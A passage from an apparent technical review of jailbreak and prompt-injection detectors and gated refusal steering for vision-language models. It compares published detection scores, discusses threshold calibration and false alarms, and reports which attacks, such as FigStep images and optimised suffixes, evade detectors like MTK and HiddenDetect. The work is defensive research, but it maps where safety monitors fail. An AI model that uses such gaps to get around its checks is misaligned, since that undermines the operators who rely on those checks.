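The reversal may come from GradSafe's use of gradients for the answer "Sure". If an attack has already made such an answer likely, the attack's gradient may no longer resemble those of known harmful prompts. The effect also depends on the model, since GradSafe scored 0.966 on UMK attacks against Qwen2.5-VL. On LLaVA, GradSafe is perfect on one attack and worse than chance on another, so its average of 0.730 misleadingly suggests a detector that is mediocre throughout.

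### Conflicting scores for HiddenDetect

HiddenDetect shows how much a published score can depend on the details of the test. Several groups besides Jiang and colleagues have tested it as a rival to their own detectors, among them Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*. All the scores below are AUROCs for the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.6:

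| Who reported it | Benign inputs | MM-SafetyBench | FigStep images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, main result | All of MM-Vet | 0.997 | 0.846 |
| Jiang and colleagues, simpler sum over layers | MM-Vet | 0.977 | 0.830 |
| Zhang and colleagues | MM-Vet | 0.968 | 0.877 |
| Hua and colleagues | A fifth of MM-Vet v2 | 0.827 | 0.577 |
| Jing and colleagues, main comparison | MM-Vet | 0.827 | 0.577 |
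| Jing and colleagues, FigStep attacks from another collection | 200 inputs from MM-Vet | – | 0.875 |
| Jing and colleagues, restyled FigStep | 218 inputs from MM-Vet | – | 0.810 |
| Jing and colleagues, restyled FigStep | 250 XSTest requests drawn as images | – | 0.170 |

The two low rows in the middle are probably a single measurement rather than two independent results. Hua et al. and Jing et al. give the same eight figures for HiddenDetect, to the last digit. Two separate runs would almost never agree that closely, especially with different benign inputs. Both papers follow the test used in the JailDAM paper, so the figures may come from there.

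All the rows use the same model, so the choice of model doesn't explain the gap, though it does matter elsewhere. In Jing and colleagues' main comparison, HiddenDetect scored 0.862 on FigStep with the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA. For Qwen-VL, Jiang and colleagues report 0.910 on MM-SafetyBench and 0.764 on FigStep, while Zhang and colleagues report 0.774 and 0.980, so the two groups disagree about which dataset is easier.

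The scoring formula also seems to have little effect. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the area under the curve with a simple sum over layers, the scores fell by only about 0.02. Other details of the code, such as the template around the user's message, could have a larger effect because the detector uses the state of the last token.

The benign inputs probably account for some of the difference. MM-Vet v2 adds newer questions, and in Liang and colleagues' tests on LLaVA, HiddenDetect's average fell from 0.867 to 0.807 when MM-Vet v2 replaced SEED-Bench. Chance could also contribute. With 50 attacks and 100 benign inputs, for example, an AUROC near 0.58 has a standard error of about 0.05. Neither effect looks large enough to explain a gap of 0.27 on FigStep.

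The other four FigStep results with MM-Vet lie between 0.81 and 0.88, as does the result for the simpler-sum variant. The best estimate for this comparison is therefore an AUROC of about 0.85, and 0.577 is probably an outlier caused by something in the set-up. The last row matters more to an operator, because a score against MM-Vet's photographs and charts is a poor guide to how the detector will perform if ordinary users send many images of text.

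JailDAM's scores conflict even more. Hua and colleagues report an overall AUROC of 0.955 on the usual test, but Zhang and colleagues measured 0.598 to 0.671 on the same three families of attack with LLaVA. Zhang and colleagues also got different results with Qwen-VL, although JailDAM uses CLIP and does not read the protected model's hidden states. This is possibly because JailDAM changes its memory during use, so its scores can depend on the order of the inputs. Different benign training data could explain why their scores were lower overall. Published comparisons should include the exact test inputs and each detector's score for every input, which would make such conflicts much easier to resolve.

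### Harmless requests that look harmful

The test should include a separate category for pseudo-malicious inputs, which are harmless requests that look malicious. For example, a shopkeeper may ask about common shoplifting methods to watch for them, or a parent may ask how to bake a bomb-shaped cake. If the detector flags such requests and its score controls steering, the system may refuse to help.

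Zhang and colleagues, a different group from JailGuard's developers, first tested this with text. They set each detector's threshold to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts, then gave it pseudo-malicious prompts from OR-Bench. SelfDefend, which uses another language model as a judge, flagged 55% of them. HSF, a small classifier on the last layer's hidden states, flagged 32%. HiddenDetect flagged 6%, and two other detectors flagged less than 5%.

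Adding pseudo-malicious prompts to the training data as benign examples gave mixed results. SelfDefend's false alarm rate fell to 26%, and it still caught 99% of attacks. SaP, which learns a boundary around safe hidden states, had a false alarm rate of 1%, down from 3%, but caught 41% of attacks, down from 73%.

With images, every existing detector in the comparison flagged more than 10% of pseudo-malicious inputs. The group took these inputs from a dataset called USB and the attacks from MM-SafetyBench:

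| Detector | FPR on LLaVA | FPR on Qwen-VL | Precision on LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailGuard | 44.5% | 23.6% | 58.6% |
| JailDAM | 27.1% | 21.4% | 62.4% |
| HiddenDetect | 23.4% | 11.5% | 57.7% |
| MirrorCheck | 21.0% | 18.3% | 76.9% |
| ECSO | 14.7% | 24.7% | 71.4% |
| CIDER | 12.4% | 12.4% | 12.9% |
| MTK | 1.4% | 7.3% | 95.4% |

JailGuard's high rate is plausibly due to inconsistent refusals. Given an alarming but harmless request, a model may answer some altered copies and refuse others, and JailGuard treats that inconsistency as a sign of an attack.

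### Manifold Trajectory Kinetics

The last row is Zhang and colleagues' own detector, Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK). At every layer, it records whether an input's neighbours are benign or harmful. MTK is based on the idea that a jailbreak combines a harmful request with material that makes the model comply. In one example with a text model, the hidden states of jailbreaks were closer to harmful requests in the middle layers and moved towards benign ones in later layers. An ordinary request should stay close to benign examples throughout.

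MTK first needs a bank of reference inputs. For vision-language models, the bank has 300 benign inputs, 50 of them pseudo-malicious, and 300 openly harmful requests with generated pictures. It contains no jailbreaks.

For each new input, MTK compares the last token's hidden state with those of all 600 references at every layer. It sorts the references from nearest to farthest and finds the positions of the 10 nearest benign ones. The average position is

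$$r_l = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} \text{rank}_l(b_j)$$

where $b_j$ is the $j$-th nearest benign reference at layer $l$. If the 10 nearest references are all benign, their positions are 1 to 10 and the average is 5.5. If 20 harmful references are nearer than any benign one, the positions are 21 to 30 and the average is 25.5.

A model with 32 layers therefore gives a list of 32 numbers. An ordinary request might have values near 5.5 at every layer, while a jailbreak's values might rise to 25.5 in the middle layers and fall back later. Using positions instead of raw distances keeps the numbers on the same scale at every layer.

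MTK then uses an isolation forest, a standard method for finding outliers, to find unusual lists. The forest repeatedly splits the benign lists at random values. A list that ends up alone after only a few splits is unlike the rest, so it gets a high risk score. The operator sets the threshold from the scores of benign inputs.

On the usual test with MM-Vet, MTK averaged an AUROC of 0.940 on LLaVA and 0.924 on Qwen-VL. HiddenDetect averaged 0.928 on LLaVA and outperformed MTK on MM-SafetyBench, 0.968 to 0.911. On text models, MTK averaged about 0.94 across ten attacks and four models and ranked first in 31 of the 40 attack-model combinations.

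MTK's advantage is much larger on pseudo-malicious inputs, but the test favoured it. Its 50 pseudo-malicious references come from USB, which also supplied the pseudo-malicious test inputs. Similarly, 200 of the text version's 800 benign references come from OR-Bench, which also supplied test inputs. Test inputs that resemble these references gain benign neighbours, which directly lowers the inputs' risk scores. Zhang and colleagues argue that the advantage comes from the representation, because adding such examples to other text detectors helped less. Testing MTK without these references, or with references from a different source, would show how much they contribute.

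The false positive rates also need to be read alongside the share of attacks caught. Zhang and colleagues give precision for the pseudo-malicious test instead, but one can work out the TPR if the test had equal numbers of attacks and harmless inputs, as the group describes for its evaluations:

$$\text{TPR} = \text{FPR} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = 0.014 \times \frac{0.954}{0.046} \approx 0.29$$

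By this calculation, MTK caught only about 29% of the attacks on LLaVA at the threshold that gave so few false alarms. HiddenDetect caught about 32%, JailGuard 63% and MirrorCheck 70%. For Qwen-VL, the calculation gives about 40% for both MTK and HiddenDetect, with fewer false alarms for MTK. MTK still looks better than HiddenDetect, but its comparison with JailGuard and MirrorCheck is unclear because they caught far more attacks but also raised far more false alarms. Comparing all the detectors at the same FPR on pseudo-malicious inputs would show which performs best.

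MTK's results also depend on choices an operator would have to make. On Llama 2, a text model, the average AUROC over three attacks was 0.938 with 800 reference prompts of each class and 0.838 with 200. Replacing the isolation forest with principal component analysis lowered it from 0.938 to 0.814. Changing the sources of the reference prompts gave an average of 0.880, with a low of 0.818.

An operator who wants to use MTK should build the bank from local traffic and use some sources of pseudo-malicious inputs only for testing. A hospital, for example, could put questions about overdoses from one department in the bank and test on questions from another. Even then, scores on a fixed test set do not show how well the detector would perform against attackers who know it.

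## Setting the alarm threshold

A detector produces a score, and an operator has to decide how high the score must be before the system acts. AUROC averages the detector's performance over every possible threshold, including many that would flag a third or half of ordinary requests, so it doesn't show how well the detector works at any particular one. An operator who can accept false alarms on one benign request in a thousand needs to know how many attacks score higher than 99.9% of benign requests.

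### High AUROC with few attacks caught

Suppose every attack scores higher than 92% of benign requests and lower than the other 8%. The AUROC is then 0.92, but a threshold that flags 5% of benign requests catches no attacks.

HiddenDetect's AUROC for FigStep image attacks on LLaVA-1.6 is about 0.85. But when Azov and colleagues ran it on the same model with a threshold chosen to flag at most 0.1% of benign validation images, it missed nearly all of the 200 FigStep images in the test.

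In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) found similar failures on four text models. They tested MTK, GradSafe, HiddenDetect and a linear probe on twelve kinds of jailbreak. One of these, SAA, adds an optimised suffix to the request. On Llama 3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 for SAA but caught only 0.2% of SAA prompts at a nominal 5% FPR. On Llama 2, MTK's scores for SAA prompts lay in a narrow band near the threshold, so it caught 11.4% of the prompts at an FPR of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. At a nominal 1% FPR, none of the four detectors caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average, although average AUROCs were as high as 0.962.

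*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports the same pattern for injection detectors and attributes it largely to poorly calibrated scores. But recalibrating the scores would not help an operator with a fixed limit on false alarms, because any recalibration that keeps the inputs in the same order leaves the TPR at a given FPR unchanged.

### How many alarms are right

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. A detector with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5% raises 950 true alarms and 0.05 × 999,000 = 49,950 false ones, so only about 1.9% of its alarms are right. In general, if a share $\pi$ of requests is malicious,

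$$\text{share of alarms that are right} = \frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}.$$

| TPR | FPR | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 950 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| 100% | 5% | 1,000 | 49,950 | 2.0% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 48.7% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 500 | 999 | 33.4% |

Catching every attack barely improves the first result, whereas cutting the FPR to 0.1% makes about half the alarms correct. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made this argument about computer break-ins. In its example, intruders produce 20 of a million daily log records. Even a detector that catches all 20 needs an FPR of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be correct. Axelsson expected that staff who saw mostly false alarms would soon ignore every alarm.

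The acceptable FPR also depends on whether an alarm leads to a refusal or only to another check. For the first stage of a two-stage system, Cunningham and colleagues therefore chose a threshold that flagged the vast majority of recorded attacks, which sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. They set the second stage to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

### Choosing a threshold from benign scores

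Developers usually set the threshold on benign inputs held out from training. They run the detector on these inputs and pick the lowest threshold that keeps the share of flagged inputs within the false-positive limit. With 10,000 inputs and a limit of 0.1%, at most ten may score above the threshold.

This rule breaks the limit about half the time, because the ten highest scores in one sample are partly a matter of luck. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, demonstrated this with 1,000 simulated datasets and proposed a stricter rule. It lets $m$ of the $n$ benign scores lie above the threshold, where $m$ is the largest number that satisfies

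$$\sum_{i=0}^{m} \binom{n}{i}\,\alpha^{i}\,(1-\alpha)^{n-i} \le \delta.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the limit on the FPR, and the sum is an upper bound on the probability that the true FPR exceeds $\alpha$. With $\delta$ = 5%, at most four of the 10,000 benign inputs may score above the threshold, instead of ten.

The rule also gives a minimum sample size. The strictest choice is the highest benign score, for which the sum is $(1-\alpha)^n$, so the developer needs

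$$n \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}.$$

For $\delta$ = 5%, a false-alarm limit of 5% requires 59 benign inputs, 1% requires 299, and 0.1% requires 2,995. The guarantee holds only if future benign requests come from the same distribution as the sample.

The developer then runs the detector on malicious validation inputs to measure how many attacks of each type it catches at the chosen threshold. If it catches too few, the developer needs a better detector, because a lower threshold would exceed the limit on false positives. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tried every threshold for three text-based injection detectors. No threshold gave any of the detectors both an F1 of at least 0.95 and an FPR of at most 10% on harmless security-related prompts from public collections. For one detector, the threshold with the best validation F1 ranged from 0.01 to 0.904 across five training runs,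 so an operator who retrains a detector must also choose a new threshold.

Some developers use other criteria. Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of the FPR and the share of attacks missed, giving false alarms the most weight. Liang and colleagues set LoD's threshold at the 90th percentile of safe scores, which allows an FPR of about 10%. That rate may be adequate for comparing detectors, but in the example above it would produce about 99,900 false alarms.

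### SALLIE: counting malicious neighbours

Azov and colleagues varied the threshold of their detector, SALLIE, separately from its other settings, which makes it a good case for studying thresholds. SALLIE stores the last token's hidden states for about 45,000 benign and 20,000 malicious training inputs, which include both text and images.

For a new input, SALLIE finds the $k$ stored examples at each layer with the most similar hidden states, measured by cosine similarity. It calculates the share of these neighbours that are malicious and averages it over a range of layers $\mathcal{L}$:

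$$p^{(l)}(x) = \frac{\text{malicious neighbours at layer } l}{k}, \qquad \bar{p}(x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\sum_{l \in \mathcal{L}} p^{(l)}(x)$$

In an invented example with five neighbours and four layers, the numbers of malicious neighbours are 5, 4, 4 and 2. The shares are therefore 1.0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4, which give a risk score of 0.75. A threshold of 0.65 flags this input, but one of 0.90 does not.

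Unlike RCS, SALLIE doesn't train a projection. A developer chooses the number of neighbours, the layers, the threshold and whether to compress the hidden states before searching them, with separate settings for text and images. Searching uncompressed states took between 0.3 and 1.7 seconds per image input, depending on the model. For Gemma-3, compressing the states to 64 numbers cut the search time from about a second to less than 0.05 seconds, with almost the same validation results.

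The group selected settings that missed the fewest attacks while flagging at most 0.1% of benign validation inputs. The validation data included 14,292 benign text prompts and 1,000 benign images, so the limit allowed 14 false alarms on text and one on images.

### Three levels of calibration

Azov and colleagues compared three ways of adapting SALLIE to a model. With shared settings, every model uses the same values, including the threshold. They chose these values to meet the limit on both Gemma-3 and Phi-3.5-vision. Threshold-only calibration selects a new threshold for each model but keeps the other shared settings. Full calibration selects all settings separately for each model. They did not use Gemma-4 to choose the shared settings, so its results show how well those settings transfer.

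The test set had 913 malicious and 600 benign text prompts, and 646 malicious and 460 benign image inputs. The table gives the F1 on each part:

| Model | Input | Shared settings | New threshold only | Full calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | Text | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Gemma-3 | Images | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Gemma-4 | Text | 0.62 | 0.79 | – |
| Gemma-4 | Images | 0.68 | 0.98 | – |
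| Phi-3.5 | Text | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Phi-3.5 | Images | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| SmolVLM2 | Text | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| SmolVLM2 | Images | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.44 |

Gemma-4 and Phi-3.5 improved so much on images because the shared threshold of 0.90 was far too high for them. The scores already separated attacks from benign inputs well on both models. Their own thresholds were 0.61 for Gemma-4 and 0.68 for Phi-3.5. The F1 scores imply that SALLIE caught about half of the image attacks on Gemma-4 with the shared threshold, and it caught 96% with the new one. On Phi-3.5, the share rose from about a third to 98%.

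Gemma-3's own image threshold was 0.899, almost the same as the shared one, so switching to it changed nothing. Full calibration helped Gemma-3 by choosing different layers.

SmolVLM2 did poorly throughout. On text, no threshold met the 0.1% limit, so the group used 0.973, which gave the fewest false alarms. The shared threshold of 0.70 gave a higher F1, but it must have raised at least as many false alarms, because it was a lower threshold applied to the same scores.

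GPT-4.1 mini, a prompted general-purpose model, reached an F1 of 0.93 on the whole test set with almost no false alarms, compared with 0.87 for the fully calibrated SALLIE on Phi-3.5. GPT-4.1 mini was weaker on images, where it missed 33% of jailbreaks and 23% of injections.

### False alarms above the limit

All the calibrated thresholds except SmolVLM2's for text had met the 0.1% limit on validation data. At that rate, the test should produce less than one false alarm on average in each group of benign inputs. The actual counts were often much higher:

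| Model | Input | False alarms, new threshold only | Attacks missed | False alarms, full calibration | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | Text | 26 of 600 (4.3%) | 22.5% | 36 of 600 (6.0%) | 23.2% |
| Gemma-3 | Images | 0 of 460 | 45.5% | 0 of 460 | 29.3% |
| Gemma-4 | Text | 14 of 600 (2.3%) | 33.3% | – | – |
| Gemma-4 | Images | 3 of 460 (0.7%) | 3.6% | – | – |
| Phi-3.5 | Text | 3 of 600 (0.5%) | 42.1% | 3 of 600 (0.5%) | 34.3% |
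| Phi-3.5 | Images | 0 of 460 | 2.5% | 49 of 460 (10.7%) | 0% |
| SmolVLM2 | Text | 12 of 600 (2.0%) | 80.6% | 1 of 600 (0.2%) | 60.1% |
| SmolVLM2 | Images | 1 of 460 (0.2%) | 77.2% | 0 of 460 | 71.8% |

The difference between the benign validation and test data probably explains much of the excess. About 98% of the benign validation prompts were exam questions, while the test used reading-comprehension questions, general instructions and hotel reviews. With full calibration on Gemma-3, SALLIE flagged 11% of the general instructions and none of the hotel reviews.

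The 49 false alarms on Phi-3.5 also show a risk of searching through many settings. Full calibration tested 175 combinations of settings for each type of input, and some combinations can meet the limit on 1,000 images by luck. It selected a threshold of 0.06 with 11 neighbours at each of eight layers, so five or six malicious neighbours out of 88 were enough to raise an alarm. By the formula of Tong and colleagues, 1,000 benign inputs are too few for a 0.1% limit even without a search, because the true false positive rate has up to a 37% chance of exceeding the limit when the threshold is set at the highest benign score.

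The miss rate also varied between attack collections. On Gemma-3, the fully calibrated detector missed only 1% of the image injections from VPI-Bench but all 140 from Astra.

### When a test shows no false alarms

With a new threshold on Phi-3.5, SALLIE flagged none of the 460 benign image inputs, but 460 inputs are too few to show that its FPR is below 0.1%. If the true FPR is $p$, the probability of no false alarms among $n$ benign inputs is $(1-p)^n$. For $n$ = 460, this is 63% if $p$ = 0.1% and still 10% if $p$ = 0.5%.

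Azov and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of zero to 0.8% for the false-alarm rate. At the upper end, a service with 999,000 benign image requests would get about 8,000 false alarms. If the service also received 1,000 attacks and the detector caught 97.5% of them, about 11% of its alarms would be correct. At the lower end, every alarm would be correct, and the test was too small to determine which end is closer to the true rate.

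If no events are observed in $n$ trials, the one-sided 95% upper limit on their rate is approximately 3/$n$. For 460 inputs that is 0.65%, slightly lower than the group's figure because their interval is two-sided. Supporting a claim of 0.1% requires about 3,000 benign inputs without a false alarm.

False alarm rates estimated from small counts above zero are also imprecise. Phi-3.5 had three false alarms in 600 text prompts, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.1% to 1.5%. The detector's true rate may be close to its limit or more than ten times the limit.

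### When to recalibrate

Updating a model can shift all of a detector's scores by about the same amount. The ranking and the AUROC then stay the same, but the old threshold flags a different share of requests. Shire and Kim (2026) measured this on text models in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They trained linear probes on one version of a model, set thresholds for an FPR of 1%, and applied both unchanged to the next version.

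The FPR at least doubled in ten of 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12% when the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B replaced the base model. Between two releases of the instruction-tuned model, the FPR fell instead, and the TPR dropped from 73.8% to 36.5%. No AUROC changed by more than 0.006. Most of the large shifts came from replacing a base model with its instruction-tuned version, which few operators would do in a running service. Of nine updates to instruction-tuned models or steps in their training, three changed the FPR by a factor of two or more.

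Resetting the threshold takes little work. Shire and Kim scored 1,000 stored benign prompts with the new model and recalculated the threshold from those scores. In the nine first-phase comparisons, mostly from base to instruction-tuned models, this brought the average FPR back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target. An operator should therefore keep a set of benign inputs, including images, and rescore it before each model update goes live. SALLIE also needs new stored states, because it must compare an input's states with neighbours from the same model.

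A threshold can raise more false alarms when the user population changes. Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. On ToxicChat, a set of prompts from real users, the same threshold flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of benign prompts, depending on the model. Thresholds set on one collection of real-user prompts transferred better to another.

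Setting the threshold on ToxicChat brought the FPR back to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but on Llama 2 the average share of attacks caught fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. Much of the earlier detection rate had depended on the extra false alarms. Operators should therefore calibrate on their own traffic where they can. They don't need to label all of it, because a strict threshold depends on the highest-scoring requests, and people can review those and remove the attacks.

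The fully calibrated SALLIE on Phi-3.5 flagged 5% of the benign inputs from MM-Vet but 37% of those from LLaVA-Bench, another set of questions about pictures. An operator who adds document scans or screenshots to a service should check each source's false positive rate separately, because a small new source can have a very high rate without changing the overall rate much.

A higher threshold fixes false alarms on a new source of benign inputs only if attacks still score above those inputs. With JailDAM, attacks did not score above benign medical questions. A detector with such scores needs retraining with benign examples from the new source.

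Adding examples of a recent attack to a detector also changes the scores of other inputs. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 800 malicious reference prompts with prompts in the style of SAA and recalibrated. On Llama 3, the share of SAA attacks caught rose from 0.2% to 100%, but the average for the other eleven attacks fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, detection fell from 43.8% to 32.4% for SAA and from 47.2% to 9.5% for the other attacks. After adding examples, an operator should reset the threshold and test the older attacks again.

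## Using the detector's score to switch on or scale steering

When a request's score passes the threshold, the system can block the request and return a fixed message, or steer the model towards a refusal that may offer a safe alternative. If someone has planted an instruction in the image, the system can steer the model to ignore it and finish the user's task.

The response can also depend on how high the score is. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) describes a defence with two thresholds. The defence leaves requests below the lower threshold alone and may refuse those above the upper one. For the uncertain cases in between, it adds examples of harmless exchanges to the prompt before the model answers.

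### Ignoring a planted instruction

Refusing is an appropriate response to a jailbreak but not to a prompt injection, where the user is the victim and still needs an answer. Refusing would also make it easy for attackers to disrupt a service, because anyone who can add a line of text to a web page could stop the model from reading that page for its users.

Steering the model to recognise harm doesn't solve this either, since an injected instruction can be harmless, such as an order to recommend the soup. In *ARGUS*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) looked for a direction that separates following the user from following the injected instruction. They gave Qwen2-VL-7B images containing an injection, followed by either the answer the user wanted or the answer the attacker wanted. At most layers, a linear classifier could tell the two cases apart almost perfectly from the last token's hidden state.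 They used the classifier's weights as the steering direction.

In ARGUS, a probe in the early layers checks for an injection. If it finds one, the system steers the middle layers towards the user's instruction. It steers the first output token with a fixed strength, and each later token only as far as needed to reach the user's side of the classifier's boundary by a set margin. The system replaces the answer with a refusal only if a last probe finds that the model is still following the injected instruction.

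On images, the share of injected instructions that the model carried out fell from 25.1% to 0.1%. The share of user tasks it completed correctly rose from 30.9% to 46.3%, close to the 49.6% it achieved on images without injections. Steering accounted for most of the drop in injected instructions carried out, since the model followed only 4.3% of them when Lu and colleagues removed the final check. An image editor that erased the injected text did slightly better on both measures, but it took about 13 seconds per image, compared with 3 milliseconds for ARGUS.

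The test was easier than real use would be. Every injection was black text on a white block beside the picture, and the clean images had no such block, so the first probe could have detected injections by their layout. A fairer test would include clean images with harmless text blocks.

An operator who wants to treat the two attacks differently also needs a detector that distinguishes between them. SALLIE puts both in one malicious class, so the operator cannot tell from its score alone whether the model should refuse or continue with the user's task.

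### Offering a safe alternative

A bare refusal is often less helpful than it could be, because someone who asks for something dangerous may have a legitimate aim that the model could serve in another way. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) steers text models to refuse first, then explain the refusal and suggest an alternative.

ALTSTEER uses two steering vectors. The refusal vector, $v_{\text{ref}}$, is the average hidden state for harmful prompts that the model refuses minus the average for harmful prompts that it answers. The alternative vector, $v_{\text{alt}}$, comes from comparing refusals that include a reason and a suggestion with one-sentence refusals of the same prompts. Kwon and colleagues remove the part of it that points along the refusal vector. The system then changes the two strengths as the answer grows:

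$$h_i' = h_i + \lambda_{\text{ref}}\left(1-\sqrt{i/T}\right)v_{\text{ref}} + \lambda_{\text{alt}}\left(1+\sqrt{i/T}\right)v_{\text{alt}}$$

Here $i$ is the position of the output token and $T$ is the maximum length, 512 tokens. On Llama 3.1, the strengths start at 1.5 for refusal and 1.0 for the alternative. By token 128 they are 0.75 and 1.5, so the model refuses first and then suggests an alternative.

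ALTSTEER steers the model only if the input's hidden states point, on average across the layers, towards the refusal vector. A jailbreak that suppresses the model's tendency to refuse may therefore never switch the steering on. This makes ALTSTEER more useful for improving refusals than for stopping additional attacks. On four sets of harmful requests, Llama 3.1 refused about as often with ALTSTEER as without it. On AdvBench, for example, it refused 92.3% of requests with ALTSTEER and 93.5% without.

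ALTSTEER raised the share of harmful requests for which Llama 3.1 offered a safe alternative from 22.4% to 61.1%. However, the share of alternatives that contained unsafe content also rose, from 8.6% to 18.0%. Because the model also offered far more alternatives, unsafe ones went from about 2% of all responses to about 13%. Some of those responses may have been unsafe before and only gained a suggestion, but an operator who cares mainly about preventing harm should prefer a plain refusal. Qwen2.5 already offered safe alternatives to 84.3% of the harmful requests, and ALTSTEER did not improve on that.

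### How detector errors limit the defence

Gated steering can fail because the detector misses an attack or because steering doesn't stop an attack that the detector caught. Every attack is either caught or missed, so the overall attack success rate is a weighted average:

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{remaining}} = \text{TPR}\times\text{ASR}_{\text{steered}} + (1-\text{TPR})\times\text{ASR}_{\text{unsteered}}$$

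Suppose the detector catches 95% of attacks, 5% of attacks succeed when the model is steered, and 60% succeed when it is not. Then

$$0.95\times 0.05 + 0.05\times 0.60 = 0.0475 + 0.03 = 7.75\%.$$

The 3% from missed attacks would remain even if steering worked perfectly.

Benign requests follow the same pattern, with the false positive rate in place of the true positive rate:

$$\text{Accuracy}_{\text{remaining}} = \text{FPR}\times\text{Accuracy}_{\text{steered}} + (1-\text{FPR})\times\text{Accuracy}_{\text{unsteered}}$$

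If the model answers 70% of benign questions correctly without steering and 40% with it, a detector with a 5% FPR gives an accuracy on benign questions of 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 70% = 68.5%. The table compares this with other ways of using the same detector and steering vector. All the numbers are invented.

| Response | Attacks that succeed | Benign questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 60% | 70% |
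| Steer every request | 5% | 40% |
| Steer flagged requests | 7.75% | 68.5% |
| Block flagged requests | 3% | 66.5% |

Steering every request stops slightly more attacks than gated steering, but makes the model much less useful to ordinary users. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) similarly found that constantly amplifying one internal feature of Phi-3 Mini, a text model, made it refuse more unsafe prompts but also more safe ones, and lowered its scores on general tests.

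Blocking is safer than steering against attacks because a blocked request cannot produce a harmful answer. The case for steering therefore depends on false alarms. A user whose harmless request is flagged gets no answer if it is blocked, but may still get a useful one from a steered model. If the steering is strong enough to make the model refuse every flagged request, it loses this advantage, and a fixed message would be simpler and safer.

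The calculation assumes that missed attacks are as dangerous as caught ones, which can be wrong in either direction. The model refused some of the attacks that JailGuard missed, so those misses did no harm. But a detector that measures the model's tendency to refuse is most likely to miss attacks that suppress refusal well, so its misses are more dangerous. If 90% of missed attacks succeeded instead of 60%, the remaining ASR in the example would be 9.25%.

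An average TPR can also hide a type of attack that the detector never catches. Suppose a test has twenty equally common types of attack, and the detector catches every attack of nineteen types and none of the twentieth. Its TPR is 95%, but an attacker who uses only the twentieth type succeeds 60% of the time. The operator should calculate the remaining ASR separately for each type of attack.

A strict threshold also reduces protection. At a TPR of 50%, which is realistic for some detectors at a very low FPR, the remaining ASR rises to 32.5%. Missed attacks account for 30 percentage points of that, and better steering could not reduce this portion.

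### Conditional activation steering

*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi et al., 2024) introduces conditional activation steering (CAST), a simple form of gated steering for text models. CAST uses one vector to decide whether to steer and another to change the model's behaviour.

The condition vector $c$ represents a category of request, such as harmful requests. Lee and colleagues collected hidden states for 4,050 harmful and 4,050 harmless prompts, averaging over all the tokens in each prompt. They used principal component analysis to find the direction in which these states varied most, which gave them $c$. The behaviour vector $v$ comes from the same procedure applied to instructions followed by the start of a refusal ("Sorry, I can't") or the start of an answer ("Sure! Let me").

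For a new input, the system projects the hidden state $h$ onto the condition vector and measures the cosine similarity between the state and its projection:

$$h' = h + f(h)\,\alpha\,v, \qquad f(h) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \text{sim}(h,\ \text{proj}_c\,h) > \theta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

For example, if $h$ is (3, 4) and $c$ points along the first axis, the projection is (3, 0) and the similarity is 3/5 = 0.6. This is above a threshold $\theta$ of 0.5, so the system adds the behaviour vector. In practice, Lee and colleagues also apply a non-linear function to the projection. In some layers harmful prompts have the lower similarity, so the system must steer when the similarity is below the threshold instead. A search over the training data picks the layer, threshold and direction of comparison that give the highest F1. For Hermes 2 Pro, the system checked layer 7 and steered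 if the similarity was below 0.048.

The test used 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new harmless ones:

| Model | Harmful prompts refused, before | With CAST | Harmless prompts refused, before | With CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% | 83.3% | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% | 90.7% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% | 86.2% | 5.2% | 6.0% |

The harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions that also supplied the harmless training prompts. The switch can be unreliable on less familiar requests, and Kwon and colleagues found that it turned steering on for many maths problems.

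An operator can combine several condition vectors into rules, such as refusing a request if it involves hate speech or asks for a legal opinion. Reversing a comparison makes the model refuse everything outside one subject, which could limit a health assistant to health questions. This restriction worked better for subjects that differ clearly from the others.

Moving CAST to a vision-language model would probably require checking the input at a later layer. A check at layer 7 of 32 may work for typed requests, but information about a hazard in a picture takes more layers to reach the text. Unless the system runs the input twice, it can steer only the layers after the check, so a later check leaves fewer layers in which to change the answer.

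### AutoSteer: a risk probe and a refusal component

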